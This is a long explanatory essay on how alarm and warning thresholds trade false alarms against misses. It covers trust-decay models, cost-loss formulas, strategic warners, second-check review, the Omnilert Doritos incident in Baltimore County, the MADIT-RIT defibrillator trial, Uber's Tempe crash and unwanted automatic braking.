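In 1,000-year simulations where protective action was free, the best policy in the model without trust was to warn at almost any probability of a flood. With trust in the model, the best threshold was fairly high, even though acting on a false alarm still cost nothing. A false alarm reduces the town's response to later warnings, which increases the damage from a later flood. Sawada and colleagues call this added damage the "implicit cost" of a false alarm.

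Towns behind high levees were more sensitive to the threshold. Floods there are rare, so residents' memory of them fades, and the agency gets few chances to earn trust with a correct warning. The best threshold rose when a false alarm reduced trust by 0.8 instead of 0.1, and fell when a missed flood reduced trust by 0.8. Better forecasts widened the gap between these two thresholds. With poor forecasts, only a narrow range of thresholds gave a decent mix of hits and errors, so the agency had little room to adjust for trust.

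Sawada and colleagues recommend getting the forecast right first and adjusting for trust afterwards, which seems sensible. But their update rule assumes that trust rises after a correct warning by the same amount that it falls after a false alarm or missed flood. Trust therefore tends to grow only if correct warnings outnumber false alarms and missed floods combined, and any system with a false alarm ratio above 50% would eventually lose all trust. American tornado warnings have had a ratio of around 70% for decades, yet Cho and Kurdzo found that a warning still cut expected casualties by more than half. For tornadoes at least, a false alarm must reduce trust much less than a correct warning increases it.

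The simulations may help explain why the field studies disagree. Losses changed little around the best threshold, and if weather services already use a threshold close to it, comparisons between regions would show only a faint cry-wolf effect. Sawada and colleagues recommend tracking how the same people respond over time.

*Modeling the dynamics of social preparedness with regional interactions* (Kotani, Ogawa and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to regions that learn from each other. In a poster abstract on this work, Ogawa, Kotani and Matsushima describe five regions arranged in a ring. Each region's preparedness responds to its own floods and warnings and to those of the other regions, though more weakly the farther away they are. When the regions were identical, sharing experience strengthened the cry-wolf effect, and the best threshold was about 0.6 to 0.7.

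When the regions had different levees, the region with the lowest levee did best with a threshold of 0.2 to 0.3, which was wrong for its neighbors. Separate thresholds would suit local needs better, but if people hear about false alarms in a neighboring region, a low threshold in one region can still reduce trust in another. The agency that issues the warnings may never see that loss in its own records.

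### Putting a price on lost trust

A one-step illustration shows how lost trust enters the cost-loss rule. Suppose each false alarm makes the user abandon the system with probability $k$, and the system's future warnings are worth $V$ to that user. Warning costs $C$, plus $kV$ if the event doesn't happen. Silence costs $L$ if it does. The system should warn when

$$C + (1-p)kV < pL, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C+kV}{L+kV}.$$

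With $C = 1$, $L = 100$, $k = 0.02$ and $V = 500$, a false alarm reduces future value by 10 units on average, ten times the value lost to the unnecessary action itself. The threshold rises from 0.01 to 11/110, or 0.10.

Missed events can drive users away too. If each one does so with probability $m$, silence becomes more expensive and the threshold is

$$p > \frac{C+kV}{L+(k+m)V}.$$

If $m$ is also 0.02, the threshold drops only slightly, to 0.092. Missed events completely cancel the effect of false alarms on the threshold when $m/k = (L-C)/C$, whatever $V$ is. In this example, a miss would have to damage trust 99 times as much as a false alarm does. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, the damage would only have to be equal.

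Whether false alarms or missed events reduce trust more is an empirical question. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025) analyzed data from Japan's 2018 floods in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*. They found more casualties where false alarms had been more frequent, but no such effect for missed events. In a tornado survey, Ripberger found that both kinds of error lowered trust.

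The illustration treats $V$ as a fixed number, but future warnings are worth less if the system rarely gives any. A designer who puts in a large $V$ gets a high threshold, under which the system does so little that the large $V$ was never realistic. The correct $V$ is the value of the system when it uses the threshold that the formula produces:

$$V = \frac{\text{saving per case}}{k\times\text{false alarms per case}+\delta},$$

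where $\delta$ is the chance per case that the system goes out of use for some unrelated reason. Maximizing this expression over the threshold leads back to the formula $(C+kV)/(L+kV)$, with both sides now consistent.

Take the same costs and the same $k$. Suppose the event happens in 1% of cases, the probabilities fall off exponentially as in Roulston and Smith's model, and the system would otherwise last 1,000 cases on average. The results, again with invented inputs, are:

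| How the designer sets the threshold | Threshold | Expected saving before the system goes out of use |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores trust | 0.010 | 45 |
| Uses a consistent $V$ | 0.025 | 79 |
| Uses the $V$ of a system that never loses users | 0.078 | 3 |

Ignoring trust loses more than two-fifths of the possible saving, because the average user leaves after about 120 cases. Overestimating $V$ is far worse, because the system hardly ever warns the user, even though they stay for almost the full 1,000 cases.

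The formula also assumes that users who leave never come back, which fits someone who turns off phone alerts for good. If trust recovers, as in the flood model, the designer should count only the value lost before it recovers, which may be a small part of $V$.

### When people act strategically

An agency that understands the cry-wolf effect may choose its warnings for the sake of its reputation. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) analyzes this as a problem of information design, meaning the choice of what to disclose to influence someone else's decision. The motivating case is the World Health Organization, which alerts member states to pandemics. In the model, an agency gets early information about recurring threats, and a stakeholder decides whether to act on its warnings. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate that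 information is.

The agency discloses everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate. When its reputation is low, it downplays threats, which amounts to setting its threshold too high for the current danger, and it does so more as its reputation improves. When its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates threats, which amounts to setting the threshold too low, and it does so more as its reputation deteriorates. Some false alarms and omissions in practice may therefore be deliberate, although the model doesn't show that any real agency behaves this way.

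The cost of being wrong can also fall on the person who gives the warning. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola et al., 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they were the only one warning. Penalties for silence can instead lead to too many warnings. Banks must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, excessive fines make banks report transactions that are less suspicious, so investigators receive more reports but less information. In both cases the warner's own $C$ and $L$ differ from society's, so even a correct formula can give the warner the wrong threshold for society.

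Terrorists, unlike floods, can react to a warning. In *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, Bakshi and Pinker (2018) modeled a terrorist who may postpone an attack when the government warns the public. If the terrorist postpones, the warning has worked, but people see no attack and assume the alarm was false, so they respond less to the next one. In equilibrium, the prospect of such false alarms leads either to long stretches of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels.

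Bakshi and Pinker recommend separating public warnings from the deployment of security forces. If extra guards always came with a public alert, the government would use up some of its credibility whenever it wanted more guards. They also find that making warnings more costly can, counterintuitively, lead the government to issue them more often.

*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who warns a decision maker about possible attacks and an attacker who can damage the expert's credibility by waiting. The delays increase warning fatigue, but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, since exaggeration would add more false alarms. As a result, an attacker who exploits warning fatigue can leave both the expert and the decision maker better off.

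A threshold based on past false alarms is wrong in these games because the warning changes the outcome. If half of the warnings that look false actually postponed an attack, the measured false alarm ratio overstates the system's errors. People still lose trust after these warnings, so the agency needs to estimate both the actual false alarm ratio and the loss of trust.

### Reputation when many errors go unnoticed

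Roulston and Smith assume that compliance reflects the system's true record, but people may see only part of it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, studied an online seller of used phones who can honestly describe a bad phone or pass it off as a good one. A public score rises after an honest description and falls after a lie, but only if someone detects the lie. If the seller lies about a share $u$ of bad phones and buyers detect a share $\gamma$ of the lies, the score settles at

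$$r^* = \frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}.$$

A seller who lies half the time, with 30% of the lies detected, has a score of 77% and an honesty rate of 50%.

Something similar could happen with alarms if people fail to notice false ones. In the southeastern tornado surveys, residents estimated the local false alarm ratio at 39%, when it was about 87%. Noticing every correct warning but only one false alarm in ten would produce that gap. This explanation is speculative, because many correct warnings also look false to people who see no tornado. If it is right, each false alarm would reduce trust much less, and the best threshold would be closer to C/L.

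Arcaklioglu and Eksin also prove that, when the score adjusts slowly, a seller who alternately builds up and uses up credibility earns no more than one who stays at the best single level. This suggests that an agency would not gain by warning very selectively for a few years to build trust and then warning frequently. Trust has a set value at each level, so a cycle that returns to its starting point uses up exactly what it built. In their simulations, however, cycles did earn more when demand was seasonal, which might matter for hazards such as hurricanes.

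The seller's gain from managing the score depends entirely on undetected lies. With the default settings, the seller makes a sale in 42% of periods if buyers take the score at face value. If buyers correct for undetected lies, this falls to 30%, which is no better than always telling the truth. Similarly, an alarm operator who benefits from unnoticed false alarms could lose a lot of trust at once if a newspaper published the full record.

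### Who loses from a higher threshold

A higher threshold withholds warnings from people who would have acted on them. Roulston and Smith's first example, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, shows who pays for the improvement in the average. Suppose the same people who comply at the low threshold also comply at the high one:

| Share of people | Behavior | Cost at threshold 0.10 | Cost at threshold 0.59 |
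|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Comply at either threshold | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| 49% | Comply only at the higher one | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 41% | Never comply | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average loss falls from 0.46 to 0.33, but it more than doubles for the people who always responded. They lose protection so that others will start to respond. That may be right for a siren, which everyone within earshot has to hear, but it's hard to justify for a phone app that could let each user choose a threshold.

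The people who lose may also be those most at risk. Someone who can't get up the hill quickly has good reason to leave at a 10% chance of a flood, however many false alarms there have been. Average cost-loss ratios and compliance rates don't show that some people are in this position.

Withholding a warning to protect credibility also raises a problem of honesty. An agency that believes a flood is 40% likely but says nothing will find its silence hard to explain if the flood comes. Roulston and Smith expect many forecasters to be uncomfortable with adjusting forecasts to compensate for the public's response. They argue that anyone who issues yes-or-no warnings is already making assumptions about users' costs and tolerance, and should either state and justify those assumptions or issue only probabilities.

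Raising the threshold also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring. With evenly spread forecasts, the average chance of the event on a day without a warning is 5% when the threshold is 0.10 and 29% when it is 0.59. People who aren't told about the change will go on treating the absence of a warning as a sign of safety when it no longer is one.

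## Probabilities, graded warnings and second checks

A yes-or-no warning discards most of what the forecaster knows. With a threshold of 10%, a 12% chance of ice and a 95% chance produce the same warning, while a 9% chance produces none. An agency can pass on more of this information by stating the probability or using several warning levels. It can also check a possible warning again before anyone responds.

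### Stating the probability

Roulston and Smith favored probabilities because a yes-or-no warning hides assumptions about users' costs. But stating a probability might help even when all users have the same costs, if it makes a false alarm look less like a mistake.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 psychology students played a contractor deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The cost-loss ratio was therefore 0.2. The students saw temperature forecasts, and some also had a decision aid that recommended salting when the chance of freezing passed a threshold.

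At the aid's normal setting, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 38 of 56 at a more cautious setting. With the extra false alarms, students followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than lowering the number of false alarms did.

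The nine extra false alarms raised the false alarm ratio only from 64% to 68%. By the central estimate from the tornado studies, that would lower compliance from 50% to about 49%, a drop that would be hard to detect with 354 students. Perhaps the number of false alarms matters more than the ratio, as Song and Wolfe suggested for drivers. But the extra recommendations presumably came on nights when a freeze was less likely, and students could see the temperature forecast, so some may have declined to salt because the night was mild.

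If both groups faced the same nights, they would have lost only $1,000 by doing so, because following the 11 extra recommendations cost $11,000 and prevented two penalties worth $10,000 in total.

Probabilities help perhaps because people judge a forecast more correct if the weather falls within the range it gave, as LeClerc and Joslyn suggested in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (2011).

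Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with firm advice more directly. In their experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half the students and 25 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round but averaged 50%, so without a forecast it was best to always buy protection at 25 tokens and never at 75. Some students saw the probability of a loss in each round, some got advice to pay or take the risk, some got both, and some got neither.

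The table shows how often students chose the better action:

| Cost of protection | Better action | Neither | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Pay (unlike the default) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| 75 | Take the risk (the default) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 25 | Take the risk (unlike the default) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| 25 | Pay (the default) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |

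Probabilities worked best when students had to depart from the default, as most hazard warnings require, while advice worked best when it matched what students would have done anyway. In the first row, which is closest to an ordinary warning, the share of students who protected themselves rose from 62% to 88% when they were given the probability.

Overall, however, decision quality hardly differed. The paper's benchmarks imply that probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at the high cost, paying for protection was best in only a quarter of the rounds. With the results weighted to reflect this, students made the better choice in about 83% of rounds with probabilities, 80% with advice and 83% with both. Students who saw probabilities were less likely to skip protection they needed, but they also bought more protection they didn't need. Their mistakes probably cost them less, since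 the average chance of a loss was lower in the rounds where they took the risk.

Bolton and Katok attribute the weaker response to advice partly to a cry-wolf effect. Firm advice sounds certain, so people lose more trust when it turns out wrong, and then they fall back on the default. In their statistical model, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the log-odds that students would depart from the default when the forecast called for it, by about 0.07 for those who saw probabilities and 0.11 for those who got only advice.

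However, the researchers counted any wrong forecast as a false alarm, including missed events, in which a loss followed a forecast that favored taking the risk. In 100 rounds at the high cost, a student would see about 28 missed events and only three false alarms in the usual sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence about forecast errors in general than about false alarms.

A follow-up with 118 students tested whether an explanation could replace the probability. Explaining how the advice followed from the cost and expected loss somewhat weakened the effect of past errors but didn't significantly increase compliance.

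Stating a probability leaves more work to users, who must compare it with their own costs. Bolton and Katok's students knew their costs exactly and had time to do this, but few households know their cost-loss ratio, and a siren can't give a probability. For phone alerts and broadcasts, a recommendation with a probability seems a good compromise, since students who got both came close to the best result in every row of the table.

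### Several levels of warning

Graded warnings reduce the probability to a few categories. In the United States, the Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch for a broad area when conditions favor tornadoes, and a local office issues a warning when one appears imminent. A likelihood alarm similarly shows an operator the system's estimate of how likely a problem is, for example with a yellow light for a possible fault and a red light for a probable one.

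An agency can recommend a different action at each warning level. During a watch, people might charge their phones and stay near shelter, which takes so little effort that it makes sense even at a low probability. The main risk is that people will ignore the lower level.

To see what this could cost, take the detector from the earlier examples, with 100 events in 100,000 cases. A single threshold of 10% catches 58 events and gives 105 false alarms. Splitting these warnings into two levels at a probability of 50% gives:

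| Level | Events | False alarms | Chance that the warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (above 50%) | 32 | 9 | 78% |
| Caution (10% to 50%) | 26 | 96 | 21% |

The upper level now has a good record because nearly all the false alarms are in the lower one. But the lower level also contains almost half of the events that the detector catches. If people ignore cautions, the agency has in effect raised its threshold to 50% without meaning to, and people respond to 32 events instead of 58. Someone who can spend $1 to avoid a $10 loss would then save about $280 instead of $420.

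In the University of Oklahoma thesis *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) studied how people respond to a low level of risk on a map. Fields showed 347 people either the usual solid red warning area or an area shaded by the probability of a tornado. Each person saw three warnings, which placed them near the beginning, in the middle and near the end of the area.

Near the beginning, people with the shaded map rated their chance of a tornado at 6.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 for those with the red map. Near the end, people with the shaded map gave lower ratings than those with the red map (3.5 compared with 4.7). Averaged over the three positions, the shaded map also produced a weaker intention to act immediately (3.8 compared with 4.1 on a five-point scale).

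Much of this drop in response is appropriate, since people in the paler zones of a shaded map face less danger. The ratings don't show whether the response there fell too far. That depends on the actual probabilities and on people's costs.

Fields interprets the falling ratings as an effect of repeated exposure. But everyone saw the three positions in the same order, so position can explain the decline. The procedure also included no outcomes that could have revealed a false alarm, so it couldn't test for a cry-wolf effect.

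The thesis also reports that people who were more tired of tornado messages trusted forecasters more. This finding is doubtful because the survey item was about whether repeated false alarms made people trust forecasters *less*. If a high score meant agreement, the correlation means that people who were more tired of the messages trusted forecasters less.

Using the same response for every threat can also weaken people's reactions. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, an investigative committee concluded that frequent lockdowns may have made the schools less vigilant about security alerts, according to Education Week (2022). The schools had responded to about 50 alerts over police chases between February and May. A separate alert level for chases might have kept full lockdowns rare, but staff could not safely have ignored those alerts, because some earlier chases had gone through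 parking lots or streets near campuses.

### Checking again before responding

A second check lets a system keep a low threshold without paying for a full response to every alarm. An AI agent that asks its user before acting relies on the same idea. If a response requires both checks to agree and their errors are independent, then

$$\text{hit rate} = h_1h_2, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = f_1f_2,$$

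where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two checks' hit rates and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their false positive rates. Multiplying two small false positive rates gives a very small one, but multiplying two hit rates also gives a lower hit rate.

Suppose the first check is the same detector at its loosest setting, which catches 95% of events with a false positive rate of 5%. A reviewer then recognizes 90% of real events and wrongly approves 5% of harmless cases. If the two checks' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the combined false positive rate becomes

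$$f_1f_2+\rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)},$$

and the same formula with $h$ in place of $f$ gives the combined hit rate. With 100,000 cases, a response costing $1 and a loss of $10, the results are:

| Arrangement | Events missed, of 100 | False alarms | Total cost, without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 5 | 4,995 | $5,140 |
| Both, independent errors | 14.5 | 250 | $480 |
| Both, correlation of 0.3 | 12.5 | 1,673 | $1,886 |
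| Both, errors overlapping as much as possible | 10 | 4,995 | $5,185 |

With independent errors, the reviewer removes 95% of the false alarms but nearly triples the missed events. That is worthwhile here, since never responding would cost $1,000. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.3, almost seven times as many false alarms get through, and using the pair becomes worse than never responding.

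Two checks that use the same evidence are likely to make correlated errors, because a misleading image can fool both the software and the person reviewing it. A different camera angle or a call to someone nearby may be more useful than a longer look at the same picture.

The reviews also cost something. If each of the 5,090 alarms takes 10 cents to review, the independent pair costs $989 in total, hardly less than never responding. A higher first threshold solves this problem. If a review costs $r$ and the errors are independent, the detector should refer a case when

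$$p > \frac{r+f_2C}{h_2(L-C)+f_2C}.$$

In the example, this threshold is about 1.8%, well below the 10% that would justify responding without a review. The reviewer then sees about 640 cases. Together, the detector and reviewer miss 30 events, give 28 false alarms and cost $464, including the reviews. The detector alone costs $579 at its best threshold.

A check also delays the response, which rules it out for most earthquake warnings. And the designer has to decide what happens if nobody completes it. At the Tolt Dam, the computer could sound the sirens itself if nobody completed the check within 20 minutes.

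### The canceled alert in Baltimore County

A second check can be right and still fail if its result doesn't reach the people who respond. On October 20, 2025, four students were waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera images for guns, raised an alert about 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had a bag of Doritos. Eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched the boys, according to the students' lawsuit as described by Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

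Omnilert's monitoring staff review possible guns before forwarding an alert, and the school district's safety staff then validate or cancel it. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, gives figures from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These figures imply that fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects required a police call. Some of the rest were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

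In Allen's case, the company's review didn't catch the error. The software gave a 90% probability of a gun, according to the lawsuit, and the monitoring staff forwarded the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the image closely resembled a gun. Shared errors like this make a second look at the same image less valuable, though a single case can't show how often they happen.

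According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

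According to the inspector general's report, quoted in The Banner, fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking with the police.

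District rules made the safety staff responsible for calling the police, and other administrators received alerts only to keep them informed. But a principal who sees an apparent gun has an obvious reason to call for help, since even a 1% chance of a shooting might justify it. After the district's review, the chance was far smaller, but the principal was still acting on the original alert.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* that the four students sued Omnilert, the school district, the county and others on November 17, 2026. Among other things, they want a court to stop the district and police from using the system until they have adequate verification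 procedures and training.

A stronger safeguard would be to send each alert only to the reviewers until they validate it. At Kenwood this would have delayed the alert to everyone else by about two minutes, which could matter a great deal if a gun were real. The system could instead alert everyone at once and replace the image with a clear cancellation if reviewers rejected the alert, and police dispatchers could check the alert's current status before sending armed officers. This would avoid the delay, but it would work only if dispatchers could see the status and always checked it.

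Neither change would help when the software misses a gun. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to identify the gunman's weapon before the shooting began. The student has yet to prove this in court, but if the allegation is right, reviewers had no alert to check.

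## Machines that brake, shock or shut down on their own

Automatic brakes and implanted defibrillators act without a human response, so their thresholds don't need to be above C/L to keep people complying with alarms. But their false alarms can injure people directly, and the thresholds must account for that harm.

Suppose that acting does harm $H$ when there is no event and prevents a net loss $B$ when there is one. The machine should act when $(1-p)H < pB$, or

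$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If acting costs $C$ whether or not it was needed, then $H = C$ and $B = L - C$, so the threshold is again $C/L$. If a false action may also lead owners, operators or regulators to switch the machine off, $H$ includes the expected value of the lost protection, as in the earlier formula with an abandonment probability.

### A randomized test in defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, with either a burst of small pacing pulses or a strong shock. Doctors used to set ICDs to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates. They believed this was necessary to prevent sudden death, even though it meant more unnecessary shocks, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*.

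The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested that belief. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

| Setting | When the ICD treats (beats per minute) | Patients | Had an unnecessary treatment | Had a treatment for a ventricular rhythm | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199, or 1 second at 200 or more | 514 | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
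| High rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 500 | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 486 | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

Both new settings cut unnecessary treatments by about three-quarters or more. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%). It was 44% lower with the delayed setting, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

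Requiring a faster heart rate helped because many rhythms between 170 and 199 beats per minute start in the upper chambers and are rarely an immediate danger. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that such rhythms caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks in an earlier trial. Waiting helped because a dangerous-looking rhythm often stops by itself. Many of the events treated under the conventional setting therefore needed no treatment, which explains why treatments for real ventricular rhythms also fell so sharply without more deaths. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a 2026 review of wearable defibrillators, notes that successfully stopping a fast rhythm doesn't prove the patient would otherwise have died.

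The direct harm of unnecessary treatment is harder to measure. In the earlier trial, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. The shocks may have damaged their hearts, but sicker hearts also produce more of the rhythms that trigger such shocks. MADIT-RIT avoided this problem in its overall comparison by randomizing patients, but that comparison doesn't show which treatments did the harm. Most of the unnecessary treatments were pacing, and the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that pacing may be harmful too.

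The size of the reduction in deaths is a little suspicious. With the high-rate setting, at most 29 fewer patients in 100 received any treatment, and 3.4 fewer died. If avoiding treatment explains the whole difference, it saved at least one life for every nine people spared. That seems like a lot, since most of the treatments were small pacing pulses. With only 71 deaths in the trial, chance may have exaggerated the benefit. The American College of Cardiology called the mortality result hypothesis generating, and Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, still described its cause as incompletely evaluated.

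The evidence that waiting is safe is stronger. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, another randomized trial, in which ICDs waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24. At 200 beats per minute, this adds about four seconds. Patients had fewer inappropriate shocks and fainted no more often. In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy," though he accepted that this would miss some important arrhythmias.

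### The price of waiting

The cost-loss rule treats a decision as a single choice between acting and not acting. A defibrillator can also wait a few seconds and decide then. Suppose the wait would settle whether the event is real, but would lose a fraction $w$ of the benefit $B$ if it is. Suppose also that a fraction $s$ of real events end harmlessly by themselves in the meantime. Acting immediately is then better than waiting only if

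$$p > \frac{H}{(1-s)(H+wB)}.$$

For a false action that does 1 unit of harm and a correct one that prevents 20, the threshold for acting immediately is:

| Benefit lost by waiting | No events end by themselves | Half of events end by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 9% | 18% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% (always wait) |

At moderately fast heart rates, patients apparently lose little by waiting and many episodes end by themselves, so these episodes are near the bottom right of the table. At 250 beats per minute, even the delayed setting in MADIT-RIT waited only 2.5 seconds.

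The trial shows that the conventional settings triggered treatment too readily for these patients, but not that automatic systems in general should be slower or stricter. A stopped truck on a highway is unlikely to move out of the way in the next ten seconds, and a car that doesn't brake until detection is certain may be unable to stop in time. The trial also provides little evidence about lost trust, because patients can't switch off an ICD themselves after an unnecessary shock. It compared only three settings, so an even longer delay might have been better or worse.

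### One second in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the system to delay its response for one second when avoiding a crash would take very hard or very abrupt braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme maneuvers.

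The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 45 to 44 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
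| 1.2 | 43 | The system predicted a collision with a "bicycle," and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Other problems arose before the delay. Every time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's later simulation, software that fixed these faults started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

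Still, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. This assumes that it braked at up to the system's limit of 7 meters per second squared, and that the braking built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash. Braking that started one second later would have barely reduced the impact speed, so $w$ in the formula for waiting was close to 1.

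Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because the system had two other restrictions. It could increase braking only slowly, which would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph even without the delay. If braking within its limits couldn't prevent a collision, the system only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe. This second restriction makes little sense as protection against false alarms, because a hazard is no less likely to be real when it is too late to avoid it.

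Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

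### Relying on a person to step in

Uber expected the operator to be the main protection in an emergency. If a person would prevent the loss with probability $v$ when the machine does nothing, acting prevents only $(1-v)B$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{H}{H+(1-v)B}.$$

With the same illustrative harms of 1 and 20, the threshold is 5% if nobody is watching. It rises to 33% if the person would catch nine emergencies in ten, and to 83% if they would catch 99 in 100. A small error in $v$ therefore changes the threshold a lot when $v$ is near 1, and designers may easily make such an error if they assume that operators follow instructions.

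The operator in Tempe had instructions to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. While the vehicle was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, including about five of the last six seconds. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

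But the NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. A system with a high action threshold intervenes less often, which makes it seem trustworthy but can also lower $v$.

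Uber's system also gave no alert when the delay began. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact might have helped even a distracted person, although that is very little time to look up, understand and brake. Volvo's simulated warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. A false warning inside a test car does much less harm than false emergency braking, so Uber could have set a lower probability threshold for warnings than for braking.

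After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed faster braking and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false hard braking. However, by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that its original concern was wrong at 45 mph.

### Unwanted braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking is now almost universal in new American vehicles. By December 2026, 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A false activation can cause a crash if the driver behind doesn't react in time.

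Complaints about this go back years. In 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, was investigating over 840 complaints about the Nissan Rogue, with reports of 14 crashes and five injuries, as Claims Journal (2019) reported. More recent cases have these totals:

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports of unwanted braking | Reported crashes |
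|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,000 | 475 | 3 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,000 | 376 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |

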